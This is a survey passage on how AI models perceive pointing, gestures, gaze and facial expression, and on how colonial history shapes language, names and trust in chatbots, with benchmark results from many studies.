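2. Divide the hand's movement into two pointing gestures and match them to "that" and "there". The hand may already be leaving the mug when the speaker says "that".
3. Extend a line from the finger into the room for each gesture.
4. Find an object for "that". The line may run through both the mug and the counter behind it, but "put" calls for something the robot can lift.
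5. Find a place for "there". If the line ends at a plate on the shelf, the speaker probably wants the mug beside the plate and not on top of it.
6. Ask if two candidates remain, for example by touching one mug and saying "This one?"

The geometry in the third and fourth steps is simple. If the fingertip is at p, the finger points in direction u (a vector of length 1), and the centre of an object is at o, then the angle between the finger's line and the object is

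θ = arccos( u · (o − p) / |o − p| ).

The smaller the angle between the line of the pointing finger and an object, the better a candidate that object is. A mug three metres away but in line with the finger is a better candidate than a spoon ten centimetres to the side.

Models often misidentify what a person is pointing at. In *Do MLLMs Understand Pointing?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested them on images from the wearer's viewpoint, as smart glasses would record them. The set includes 10,567 questions about simulated rooms and 1,162 about real places, such as shops, streets and zoos, where eight volunteers pointed at things that interested them. People answered 95.9% of a sample correctly. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 62.7%, and random guessing gives about 30%.

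Li and colleagues sorted 400 wrong answers from two models by hand. In most of them, the model had either picked something right next to the finger or ignored the gesture in favour of a more conspicuous object. In one photograph, a user points at a white jacket, but both models chose a brown one that appears closer to the finger in the flat image.

Mentioning the gesture in the question, as in "the object I am pointing at", didn't help Gemini 3 Pro. It scored 72.6% on such questions about real scenes and 72.8% on questions that just used "this". In simulated rooms it did worse with the explicit wording. The questions also differed in other ways, but the result suggests that the model has more trouble following the line of the finger than realising that it should.

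Training only on the simulated rooms raised the score of a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, from 58.1% to 72.0% on the real scenes, level with Gemini 3 Pro. This suggests that a shortage of suitable training examples is probably a large part of the problem. *Do You See What I Am Pointing At?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for video, where understanding a question such as "Should I use this one?" depends on following a moving hand.

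### Emblems and American defaults

In 1992, President George H. W. Bush greeted onlookers in Australia with a V sign, palm inwards. He meant it to be friendly, but the gesture is obscene there. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) mentions his mistake as a reason to test whether AI systems would make similar ones.

Their dataset, MC-SIGNS, covers 288 of the possible pairings of 25 emblems with 85 countries. For nearly every pair, five people from the country's region rated the gesture as hateful, offensive, rude or not offensive, explained what it meant, and described where to avoid it. A pair counted as offensive if at least three raters chose any negative label or at least one chose "hateful".

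Yerukola and colleagues then showed models a picture of each gesture and asked how offensive it was in the country concerned. Two measures summarise the answers:

recall = offensive gestures the model flags / all offensive gestures

specificity = harmless gestures the model passes / all harmless gestures

GPT-4o caught 87% of offensive gestures (its recall) but wrongly flagged 58% of harmless ones, a specificity of 42%. High recall alone doesn't show that a model can distinguish the two, because a model can reach 100% by calling everything offensive. Gemma-2B, a small text model, came close to doing so, with a recall of 99% and a specificity of 1%. Lenient labels are also unlikely to explain GPT-4o's false alarms, since a single "hateful" rating was enough to keep a gesture out of the harmless group.

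When given a description of a specific scene, such as a man making the gesture at a women's community meeting, models that could see images flagged more gestures of both sorts, so their judgement didn't improve.

Models made the opposite error, approving or suggesting offensive gestures, when the question started from what the user wanted to express. Americans cross their fingers for luck, but in parts of Vietnam the gesture is obscene and especially offensive to women. Yerukola and colleagues took ten gestures with a harmless or friendly American meaning and asked models about countries where they offend. GPT-4o was shown a picture of the gesture and asked, for example, whether one could use it to wish somebody luck in Vietnam. It wrongly said yes 82.8% of the time. GPT-4, which worked from text and had to name a gesture itself, suggested the offensive American one in 36.2% of cases. The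 image generator DALL-E 3 drew the offensive gesture in 84.1% of cases.

So the same model could flag too many gestures as offensive when asked to rate them, and too few when asked for advice. The two tests used different sets of gestures, so their results can't be compared exactly. But a traveller is much more likely to ask how to wish someone luck than to ask how offensive a gesture is, and the friendly purpose of the question seems to have made the model more likely to use the American meaning.

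GPT-4o came out in 2024 and DALL-E 3 in 2023, so these models are now old. *NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) is a later test that uses 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The images in each pair differ in one detail that matters locally. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with four koi in one image and three in the other. The plate with four koi is offensive because the Japanese word for "four" sounds like the word for "death", while the plate with three is unremarkable. A model has to label each image as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and it scores only if it labels both images in a pair correctly.

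| Model | Pairs correct from images | Pairs correct from written descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25.3% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.7% | 45.3% |
| GPT-4o | 16.3% | 37.2% |

Random labels would get about 11% of pairs right. GPT-4o did only a little better, and its successors improved on it modestly. Replacing the image with a description of the cue in words, such as "a pair of chopsticks standing upright in a bowl of rice", helped every model in the table considerably. But even GPT-5.2 still failed on more than half the pairs, which suggests that the models have gaps in their knowledge of local norms as well as in their visual perception.

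The low scores are a poor measure of how often the models would offend somebody, because almost two thirds of the pairs contrast a culturally meaningful act with a neutral one, and confusing those rarely hurts anyone. Missing an offensive act is more serious, and the best models were worst at recognising those acts. *NormViz* also covers gifts, dining and festivals, so its overall score doesn't show whether newer models would still recommend crossed fingers in Hanoi. Like MC-SIGNS, it treats each country as one culture.

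### Who is looking at whom

Gaze often shows whom a speaker is addressing. If a mother says "You're next" in a room with three children, they can tell which one she means by where she is looking. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Mistake Head Orientation for Gaze Direction*, varied head and eye direction separately and found that vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, mostly followed the head. Such a model would miss a guest's glance at the clock if she kept her face towards the host. Fine-tuning helps, but Wang (2026), in *Eyes on VLM*, found that general models still lagged behind programs built specifically to track gaze.

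In a group, a model also has to match each glance and gesture to the right person and keep track of the order. *GRASP* (Kim, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for this, built from 46,000 video clips (749 hours) of television dialogue, conversations and social games. Software tracked each person through a clip, gave them a visible label such as P0 or P1, and estimated twice a second where they were looking. It used these estimates to detect events such as mutual gaze, or one person following another's gaze. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified four types of gesture (pointing, showing, giving and reaching) and wrote 290,000 questions from the combined record. One question is whom a player is making eye contact with just as he starts pointing at a card.

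On a test set of about 1,000 questions, the models did better with hands than with eyes:

| Model | Gaze | Gesture | Both together | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.8% | 67.6% | 44.3% | 50.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 60.4% | 39.0% | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.2% | 46.5% | 37.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32.8% | 59.0% | 40.8% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after training on GRASP | 48.0% | 64.4% | 45.6% | 52.6% |

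Some of these errors come from flaws in the test. Four people checked about a quarter of the questions and found only 74.2% of those clear and supported by the video. For questions about the order in which people looked at something, the figure was 42.9%. Gemini may also have had an advantage on gestures because it had labelled them, though it also led the other two commercial models on gaze, where separate software supplied the labels.

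The training method behind the last row rewards a model for naming the right people in its reasoning. If P is the share of the people it names who really took part in the event, and R is the share of the participants it names, the reward is

r = P × (1 + R).

If P0 and P2 are exchanging a look, naming only those two scores 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Naming only P0 scores 1.5, and adding one bystander to the correct pair scores 1.33. Listing everyone in a room of six scores 0.67. This term counts for less than a correct answer, but it discourages the model from inventing a plausible story about whoever is on screen. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers and a proper format, raised Qwen3.5-9B to 44.6%. With the new reward and a small one for writing out gaze and gesture evidence, the model reached 52.6%.

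To check that the model wasn't just repeating names from the question, Kim and colleagues changed the labels in the text but not in the video. Accuracy fell to 32.0%, so the trained model relied on matching the text to the people on screen. The skill carried over only slightly to a test of who is speaking to or about whom in social games, where training raised the average from 61.6% to 62.1%.

### Whether ordinary training makes it worse

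In *SocialFusion*, Tahboub, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose that social perception is weak in vision-language models because of how developers train the image encoder, the counterpart of the audio encoder in a speech model. Developers usually take an encoder that already works and train it further together with the language model. Tahboub and colleagues argue that this further training damages the encoder's grasp of social detail, an effect they call "social degradation".

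One study compared the encoders of three small open models before and after joint training. The comparison covered hand gestures, gaze targets, facial expressions, relationships between people, and whether someone is looking at the camera. The study also trained linear probes on the encoders' output to assess the encoders separately from the rest of each model.

For MolmoE, the probe's accuracy fell from 50.1% to 40.2% on facial expressions and from 90.9% to 79.7% on gestures. For Qwen2-VL, it fell from 50.0% to 45.2% on expressions but rose from 79.0% to 86.4% on gestures. For Sail-VL, it hardly changed on expressions and rose slightly on gestures.

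That pattern shows that vision-language training can harm social perception, though not that it generally does, so developers should test for it. All three models are far smaller than the commercial systems in the GRASP test, which may have learned from enough images of people to make up for any loss.

Tahboub and colleagues connected an encoder that had not gone through joint training to a small language model and left the encoder unchanged. Training on all five tasks together improved every measure, whereas the three existing models often got worse at one task as they learned the others. Training on gaze can evidently help with expression, and vice versa, if the image features keep enough detail.

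### Using visible cues in a conversation

Better perception helps only if a model uses it. In *Can Agents Read the Room?*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test called AgentViSS from 240 scenes in the first season of the sitcom *Friends*. Models play the characters and improvise the conversation. Each character has a way of handling information, such as withholding it, and an attitude to conflict. The models also get a group picture and portraits, which an image generator can alter as moods change. In one scene, Chandler claims to be fine but looks dejected, and a model playing Monica well notices this and comforts him.

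Wan and colleagues tested two ways of using the pictures. In the direct version, the model received the images and wrote its next line immediately. In the described version, it first described the visible expressions and postures, then used that description to decide what to say. Three models served as judges, and a partly achieved goal counted as a quarter of a full success.

The models stayed in character almost perfectly either way. The difference appeared in how well they adapted to the other characters' signals, where the average over seven models was 49.6 out of 100 with descriptions and 31.2 with images alone. For four of the models, people also rated the descriptions from 1 (poor) to 3 (good):

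| Model | Adapting, with description | Adapting, images only | Quality of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.8 | 34.1 | 2.94 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 61.7 | 30.6 | 2.71 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.3 | 34.0 | 2.58 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.4 | 40.9 | 2.09 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 described faces and postures almost flawlessly, but its score fell by more than half when it didn't have to write the description down. This is the same perception–action gap that appeared with sound. Writing descriptions helped the smallest model least, probably because its descriptions were worse, especially for group pictures. Even without descriptions, every model did better with images than with the dialogue alone.

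The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. As with the written notes in *Hear2Act*, part of the benefit may come from the instruction itself, and Wan and colleagues didn't test whether a reminder to look at the faces would help without the writing. The judges read each character's emotional state as text, which may have favoured players that had put emotions into words. Two of the three judges, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, were also among the models under test. *Friends* is also a comedy, and its characters show their feelings more plainly than most people do in everyday life.

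The AgentViSS simulation assigns each character an emotion and then draws a face to match, so, unlike in real life, there is a correct answer about what the character feels.

### What a face can reveal

The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that a few basic emotions, including anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, each produce a characteristic expression in people everywhere. His best-known evidence came from the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, many of whom had had little contact with outsiders. In a study he published with Wallace Friesen in 1971, Fore participants heard short stories, such as one about a man whose child has died, and chose the photograph of a face that fitted each one. Their choices mostly matched what Americans would expect, although they didn't reliably tell fear from surprise. Ekman also thought that every culture has "display rules" about when to hide,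 soften or exaggerate an expression, so a person's face doesn't always show what they feel.

Tahboub and colleagues cite this work as settled psychology, and plenty of engineering papers do the same. Psychologists are much more divided. In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who didn't all start from the same theory of emotion, published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of the evidence on whether facial movements reveal emotions. They found three weaknesses:

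- **Reliability.** People often feel an emotion without making the expected face. In the studies they reviewed, adults scowled in well under half of the cases in which they were angry.
- **Specificity.** The same face accompanies other states. People also scowl when they concentrate, hear a bad pun or have a stomach ache.
- **Generality.** Results vary between cultures and situations, and too few studies look beyond a handful of countries.

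They also objected to the method of the classic experiments. People agree more often when they must match a photograph to a story or a short list of emotion words than when they describe the face freely. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported in 2016 that many adolescents in the Trobriand Islands, where Malinowski had worked, saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear.

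Defenders of a closer link replied that the review had concentrated on a few stereotyped poses. Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and others argued in the same journal that expression is much richer than six faces and includes the voice and body. In 2021, Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to look for 16 kinds of expression in six million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to occur in similar contexts around the world, such as weddings or sporting events. This is good evidence against the idea that expressions vary without any pattern. But the network was trained on labels from human raters, all English speakers in India, and knowing that a video shows a wedding doesn't establish what anyone there felt.

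Researchers have continued to argue about how reliably facial expressions indicate emotion. Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols combined studies that measured both emotions and faces, and concluded in 2021 that most people who feel a basic emotion don't show the predicted expression. Zachary Witkower and colleagues replied in 2023 that, in the same data, the expressions occurred with their predicted emotions more often than chance. Both conclusions can be true, because the link may be real but too weak for a machine to infer what one person feels at one moment.

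The measures from the gesture test make this concrete. Treat a scowl as a test for anger, and suppose that people scowl in 30% of their angry moments (recall) and don't scowl in 95% of their other moments (specificity). If a person is angry 5% of the time, then

P(angry | scowl) = (0.30 × 0.05) / (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 0.24.

A model that labels every scowl "angry" would be wrong about three times in four and would miss 70% of the anger. At a complaints desk where half the customers are angry, the same scowl would make anger about 86% likely. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the social setting can affect the answer more than the face does. A weak cue can still be useful, since the scowl raised the probability of anger in both settings.

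High scores on expression benchmarks don't show that a model can tell how people feel. AffectNet, the dataset that Tahboub and colleagues used, contains about 450,000 photographs. Annotators sorted them into eight emotional categories by looking at them, and nobody asked the people pictured how they felt. A model that matches those labels has therefore learned what faces look like to annotators.

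A model is more reliable if it describes movements separately from the emotions it infers from them. Someone else can check "Her brows are lowered and her lips are pressed together" against the picture, but "She is angry" is a guess about her mind. If that guess enters a stored note or a report to her manager, the next reader may take it for a fact. The guess needs support from what she has said and what has just happened, and she should be able to correct it.

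A reply often doesn't need to depend on a guess about what the user is feeling. If a pupil scowls at a problem about fractions, a tutoring program can offer a hint, which suits a child who is concentrating as well as one who is fed up. Telling the child that they seem angry would help in neither case. European Union law also largely forbids systems that infer emotions in schools, so the program may not be allowed to make that inference in class.

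## Historical context: colonisation and its effects on language and trust

Historical context consists of the past events that affect how people speak, how they interpret words and whom they trust. A chatbot can state historical facts correctly and still fail to take this context into account. For example, it might give the exact dates of British rule in Nigeria and then treat a Nigerian user's English as a series of mistakes.

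Historical context also includes events that a record of earlier chats would leave out. A chatbot's notes may include a woman's question about asthma from last spring, but they won't include the fact that her grandmother attended a mission school that punished children for speaking their own language. That history may be why the family speaks English and why the woman dislikes official forms.

*Decolonising global health evaluations* makes a related distinction between cultural competency, which is knowledge of a culture, and cultural safety, a concept from Māori nursing that requires professionals to examine their own power over patients. A nurse who learns a few local greetings gains some competency. To provide culturally safe care, she also needs to understand why a patient might fear that a remark about home life will reach the child protection service.

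Colonisation affects conversations today in at least three ways. It changed which languages people speak and how they speak them, it gave some words and names political connotations, and it influenced which institutions people trust.

### English after empire

Britain used English for government, the higher courts and much of the schooling in its colonies, and many colonies kept using it after British rule ended. A cancer survivor in Hong Kong may ask a chatbot about her treatment in English because her medical records are in English, even if she could describe her pain more precisely in Cantonese. *Large Language Model Chatbot Responses to Cancer Survivorship Questions in Hong Kong* therefore tests four models on 25 questions in both English and Chinese.

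In India and Nigeria, English became a shared language for people with different first languages, and it developed local forms. An Indian manager can "prepone" a meeting, which means moving it to an earlier time. A Nigerian who says "sorry" to someone who has just tripped is offering sympathy, not admitting fault. A chatbot that misread this as an apology might advise the speaker on how to make amends.

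Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, tested how OpenAI's models responded to ten varieties of English. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo about 50 informal messages in each variety, such as letters with family news. They counted ten distinctive features of each variety in the messages and replies, and noted the spelling. The table shows seven of the ten varieties.

| Variety | Features kept in replies | American spelling in messages | American spelling in replies |
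|---|---|---|---|
| American | 78% | 47% | 52% |
| British | 72% | 4% | 33% |
| Indian | 16% | 0% | 36% |
| Nigerian | 13% | 2% | 45% |
| Kenyan | 10% | 4% | 38% |
| Singaporean | 3% | 1% | 14% |
| Jamaican | 2% | 1% | 23% |

Losing these features may be acceptable, because a Nigerian who writes to a chatbot may not want it to imitate her. The change from British to American spelling is harder to defend, because a pupil in Lagos who copies "color" from a reply into her homework may lose a mark.

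Fleisig and colleagues also had native speakers rate 879 replies on five-point scales. GPT-3.5's replies to messages in the eight varieties other than standard American and British English scored 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for understanding the message. Telling the model to match the writer's style increased the stereotyping. When both models imitated the writer, GPT-4's replies were rated better than GPT-3.5's for understanding the message but worse for stereotyping. One rater from Singapore called GPT-4's exaggerated local English "slightly cringeworthy".

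The American and British messages came from Reddit, while the Indian and Nigerian ones were personal letters, so this difference may explain part of the gap. Most of the raters also lived in Europe or North America. OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the figures describe ChatGPT in its first years, not current systems. The results on imitation still suggest that developers could sensibly aim for a model that understands the user's variety of English and keeps their spelling without imitating their dialect.

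#### Aboriginal English

*Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (Hutchinson, Rodríguez Louro and colleagues, 2025) describes a variety of English that grew out of forced contact. At various times, Australian governments took Aboriginal children from their families and forbade pupils to speak their own languages. About 80% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people now speak Aboriginal English, which has its own pronunciation, vocabulary, grammar and conversational habits.

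The conversational habits may matter most for chatbot design. Many Aboriginal speakers find direct questions awkward or offensive, and some say "yes" to a non-Indigenous questioner even when they haven't fully understood, which linguists call gratuitous concurrence. If a health chatbot asks, "Do you understand how to take these tablets?", a "yes" is weak evidence that the user understands. Inviting the user to talk through when they'll take each one would reveal more. This works for patients of any background, so the chatbot needn't guess who is Aboriginal.

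Speech recognition can erase choices that speakers made on purpose. Developers usually score it by word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of words the software substituted, left out and inserted, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose a ten-word sentence contains "Blak", a spelling that some Aboriginal people have chosen for themselves. A transcript with "Black" then has an error rate of 10%, although the two words sound the same. If the "correct" transcript has "Black", software that writes "Blak" gets the penalty instead. Hutchinson and colleagues plan to build a list of accepted spellings into the score, and to interview community members about which differences matter to them.

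### Names that take a side

In 1613, a royal charter renamed the town of Derry, in the north of Ireland, "Londonderry", after the London companies that were paying to settle it with Protestants from Britain. Many Irish nationalists still say Derry, and many unionists say Londonderry. Either name correctly identifies the city, but a chatbot that uses one in a wedding invitation could annoy guests who use the other.

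Some names also describe what they refer to, so they can be inaccurate as well as partisan. The names given to the events of 1857 in India are an example. That May, Indian soldiers in the army of the East India Company, which governed much of India for Britain, rose against their officers at Meerut. They marched to Delhi and declared the Mughal emperor, Bahadur Shah Zafar, their leader. Peasants, landowners and dispossessed rulers joined them across northern India. Rebels killed British women and children at Kanpur, and British troops killed large numbers of civilians when they retook Delhi. In 1858, Britain ended the company's rule and began to govern India directly.

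British writers long called the 1857 uprising in India the Indian Mutiny. Mutiny is a crime that soldiers commit against officers they have a duty to obey, so the word leaves out the civilians who rebelled and implies that the East India Company's authority was legitimate. Many Indians prefer "the First War of Independence", which the nationalist V. D. Savarkar popularised in a 1909 book. That name has problems too, because Sikh regiments fought for the British and most of the company's soldiers in Madras and Bombay didn't rebel. The Indian historian R. C. Majumdar denied that it was a national war of independence. Historians now often write "revolt", "rebellion" or "uprising".

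#### Two students ask the same question

Suppose a student in Delhi and a student in London each ask a chatbot, "What caused the 1857 mutiny?" The chatbot can use the word "mutiny", replace it or explain it.

The case for using "mutiny" is that the students chose the word, perhaps from an essay title, and asked about causes, not vocabulary. But a chatbot that repeats it without comment accommodates, in Lewis's sense, the presupposition that the events were a matter of army discipline, which can distort the answer. A list of the causes of a mutiny might mention only the new rifle cartridges, which soldiers believed the army had greased with cow and pig fat, and leave out causes of the wider revolt, such as the company's heavy land taxes and its annexation of the kingdom of Awadh in 1856.

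Replacing the term with "the 1857 uprising" allows for those causes without a lecture. But a student who knows only one name may be unsure whether the chatbot means the same event, and won't learn why the names differ. Switching to "the First War of Independence" only for the Delhi student would be worse, because the chatbot would be choosing a side for her based on where she lives.

Explaining the term is a small example of what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call context elucidation. The chatbot might begin, "British books long called this the Indian Mutiny, and many Indians call it the First War of Independence. It began among soldiers, but many civilians joined." This gives the student both names and a reason to look at more than the soldiers' part in the revolt. But someone who only wants to know the year doesn't need the explanation, and a chatbot that discussed every loaded word would be tiresome.

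If a student asks about causes, explaining seems best, and the same opening suits both students. If a student asks for a date, the chatbot can use that student's word. If a student quotes a British officer's letter, the chatbot has to keep "mutiny" as the officer wrote it. So the choice depends much more on the task than on the city. The student in London may have grandparents from Lucknow, and the student in Delhi may be preparing for a British exam. If the exam board expects a particular term, either student can mention it.

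Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026) would deny that any of these answers is neutral. In *From Bias to Positionality*, they argue that calling a model biased requires a standard that it departs from, and that general conversation often has no such standard. They suggest asking instead what position a model's answers reflect, and how its training data, later training, system prompt and the conversation itself produced that position.

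Their argument applies to the names for 1857, since even "rebellion" can imply a lawful ruler. But some names are still more accurate than others. "Mutiny" poorly describes villagers attacking moneylenders. An answer that includes the killings at Kanpur but omits those in Delhi is misleading whichever name it uses.

### How models answer questions about disputed history

*Preserving Historical Truth* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models repeat distorted accounts of the past. Its dataset, HistoricalMisinfo, contains 500 contested events from 45 countries. Each comes with a summary of mainstream scholarship and a revisionist version that a government or movement has promoted. The events date from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries, so the dataset doesn't cover the events of 1857.

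The researchers turned each event into 11 kinds of request, such as a textbook passage, a museum label or a social media post, and gave the resulting 5,500 prompts to five models. Three judge models then decided whether each answer was closer to the mainstream account. The table shows how often answers were not closer to that account, first by majority vote and then according to the most lenient and the strictest judge.

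| Model | Majority vote | Most lenient judge | Strictest judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 8.3% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 18.5% | 33.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 28.5% | 39.1% |

The models endorsed a false account outright in less than 1% of their failures. Omission was much more common. In 54.5% of GPT-4.1-mini's failures, or about 6% of all its answers, the model mentioned the event but left out or softened the worst of it. For example, an answer about 1857 might say only that "order returned to Delhi". Grok-3-mini's most common failure was to present the two versions as equally valid. All five models moved sharply towards the revisionist version when asked for it.

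The ranking of the models is more reliable than the percentages, because the judges broadly agreed on the order but not on the rates. No professional historians helped compile the reference accounts. One of the 11 formats requires arguments on both sides, so a judge could mark a model down for following instructions. All five models were small or medium-sized, so the leading chatbots may do better.

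#### When the answer depends on the language

In *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History*, Cocu, Cristia and Dumitran (2025) gave 13 models 14 statements about Romania's past in Romanian, Hungarian, Russian and English. The models had to answer yes or no, then rate their agreement from 1 to 10, then write an essay. Their ratings often contradicted their yes-or-no answers.

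One statement was that Romanians formed most of Transylvania's population in 1918. Hungary had governed the region until then, and its own 1910 census recorded a Romanian majority. Yet answers in Hungarian scored only 0.38 out of 1 for agreement with the consensus across all models and languages. Answers in Russian scored 0.15 on whether the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu's early contributions to people's welfare were "irrefutable".

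Some of this variation is noise. When the researchers repeated a yes-or-no question four times in the same language, the models gave the same answer every time in only 75% to 81% of cases. The instructions also ruled out "It depends", a sensible answer to some statements, such as the claim that Vlad the Impaler's cruelty was pathological. Still, the largest differences follow national disputes too closely for chance to explain them all. A student who asked about 1857 in Hindi might likewise get a different account from one who asked in English, although we can't tell from the Romanian evidence how different it would be.

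#### Colonial photographs

*‘We can see a savage’* (Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,800 captions that the AI image service Midjourney generated for photographs of "human zoos", nineteenth- and twentieth-century exhibitions of colonised people. The researchers found that 54.5% of the captions flattened or ignored people's culture, 41.6% reduced them to ethnic types, 28.4% made them seem exotic, 26.8% made them seem childlike, and 11.1% described them as animals or objects. Some captions fell into several groups. One caption called traditional wedding clothes a "costume".

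The organisers of these exhibitions arranged the scenes to make people look exotic, so a caption that describes only what is visible will repeat that portrayal. A historian would begin by explaining who put the people there and why. Midjourney's training data included modern criticism of colonialism as well as colonial archives, so a lack of information probably doesn't fully explain its captions. But Midjourney is mainly a tool for making pictures, and the researchers chose it partly for its expressive language. A chatbot that gives historical explanations might do better with the same photographs.

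### Trust and the authority to speak

Suppose a welfare agency's chatbot asks an Aboriginal mother whether she has enough food for her children. A truthful "no" could get her a voucher. But she may fear it will start a child protection file, because officials took children from families like hers in her grandmother's time. If she says everything is fine and the chatbot accepts that answer, she gets no help.

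Her distrust might be reasonable, so a warmer tone would be the wrong remedy. It would encourage her to trust the agency without giving her more reason to. Before asking a question, the chatbot could instead tell her who will see her answer and how to reach a person. The agency then has to make sure this information is true.

Recent experience can reinforce older distrust. In the 2010s, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme began using automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. In *‘No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility’*, Carlson and Worrell (2026) cite the scheme as an example of what can happen when automated systems enter institutions that already distribute power unevenly. For their project, described in the report *Relational Futures*, they surveyed 36 people and spoke with 22 in yarning circles, which are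 group conversations in an Indigenous storytelling tradition. The Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander participants had limited trust in AI, and many were willing to refuse it.

Carlson and Worrell also showed participants a picture of an "AI Elder" that might help people reconnect with their culture. The participants asked who it would speak for and answer to. An elder's authority comes from relationships and obligations within a community as well as from knowledge, so giving the machine more facts wouldn't resolve this concern. Participants weren't simply hostile to AI, though, and one was most worried that Indigenous people would "get left behind" if they had no part in designing it.

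#### Welcome to Country

Chatbots have confused two Australian customs that differ in who has the authority to perform them. In a Welcome to Country, an elder or another representative of the traditional owners welcomes visitors to their land. Anyone may give an Acknowledgement of Country, which pays respect to those owners.

Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot with requests a teacher might make, as they describe in *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education*. When they asked for a Welcome to Country, ChatGPT praised the request and gave guidance for an Acknowledgement of Country, but kept calling it a Welcome. Copilot explained the difference correctly, then added made-up phrases in an Indigenous language without being asked. They published the research in the *British Journal of Sociology of Education*, according to La Trobe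 University's *GenAI and teaching Indigenous history*.

ChatGPT also invented documentaries about Indigenous Australians in the Second World War and gave detailed advice on finding them. In a physics lesson, it contrasted Indigenous perspectives with "scientific explanations of flight", as though Indigenous people had no science.

Alterator and colleagues give examples rather than failure rates, so their test can't show how common these mistakes are. By December 2025, they also acknowledged that ChatGPT might warn a user that only an elder can deliver a Welcome. Developers can evidently correct the confusion of terms. The invented phrases are a more serious problem, because a teacher who needs help with the ceremony is unlikely to recognise them as false.

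In *Generative AI and Australian First Nations Representation* (2025), McMaster, Morrison and colleagues told AI tools to speak as an Australian First Nations person and found the results superficial and often stereotyped. A model could avoid much of this by quoting named Indigenous authors instead of speaking as a member of the group.

#### Evaluations by Indigenous users

Few studies have Indigenous people judge a chatbot's answers to their own questions. *Indigenous Knowledges and Perspectives in the Age of GenAI* (2025) reports that a systematic search found no peer-reviewed work on generative AI and Indigenous communities in universities.

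One of the closest examples in health care is a pain-reporting app rather than a chatbot. First Nations youths in Canada helped to develop it and then tested it. *Development and Testing of the Kids Hurt App* advises health workers to consider each patient's "unique historical legacies", ways of communicating and possible intergenerational trauma, since these may influence what the patient reports. Only two communities took part, and the app wasn't available in the participants' language at the time. The same difficulty arises when a chatbot asks for a pain score from 0 to 10, because a low number may reflect what a patient expects to happen after admitting to pain.

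### The decolonial critique and its critics

Shakir Mohamed, Marie-Therese Png and William Isaac wrote the best-known decolonial critique of AI, *Decolonial AI* (2020). They argued that AI repeats colonial patterns when, for example, companies test systems on people in poorer countries or pay them little to label data, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. Scholars use the word "coloniality" for patterns of power that outlast colonial rule.

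*A Material Lens on Coloniality in NLP* (Held, Harris and colleagues, 2023) looks for colonial patterns in about 58,000 research papers on natural language processing (NLP). Throughout the field's seven decades, institutions in Western Europe and in countries that British settlers founded, such as the United States and Australia, produced more than 60% of the papers. More than 60% of the research also concerned Western European languages. Held and colleagues argue that the inequality tends to grow because researchers build each new dataset and model on earlier ones.

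Critics object to the common term "low-resource language" for a language with too little data to train a model. Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024), in *It's how you do things that matters*, prefer "under-served" because it puts the responsibility on the people who build the technology. They point out that Latin has enough data for Google Translate, though few people speak it. The amount of text in a language depends heavily on who had the power and money to write, print and digitise it.

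#### Too much from one cause

*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) compares how widely people use each of 7,613 languages with how much of it appears online. It classes 27% of these languages as "Invisible Giants", which rank above the median for use but below it for digital presence. These languages are concentrated in formerly colonised regions, and Khanna and Li treat the pattern as a continuation of colonial hierarchies.

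Khanna and Li overstate their finding when they describe about 2,000 invisible languages as having millions of speakers. Only around 400 languages in the world have even one million, and a language can rank above the median with far fewer.

Colonisation, wealth and later language policy all seem to affect how much a language is used online. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but much less online presence than Icelandic, which has about 320,000. Dutch rule in Java is part of the background, but in 1928 Indonesian nationalists chose a form of Malay, not Javanese, as their national language. It is now called Indonesian, and many Javanese speakers write in it online. Iceland was under Danish rule until the twentieth century, but it is rich and has one dominant national language. A count of web pages can't separate the effects of these three factors.

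#### Whether better data would be enough

Another objection is that these are ordinary data problems, and that models will improve as developers collect more text and speech. This has some merit. More examples greatly improved a small model's understanding of pointing, and recordings of Aboriginal English may well help speech recognition.

Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) argue in *Think Outside the Data* that more data would not be enough. They interviewed 22 experts who work on detecting harmful content in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. Several argued that tools designed around English work poorly for languages that build long words from many parts. In one case, software reduced a Tamil word common in sexual harassment to a stem meaning "sprout", and so missed the abuse.

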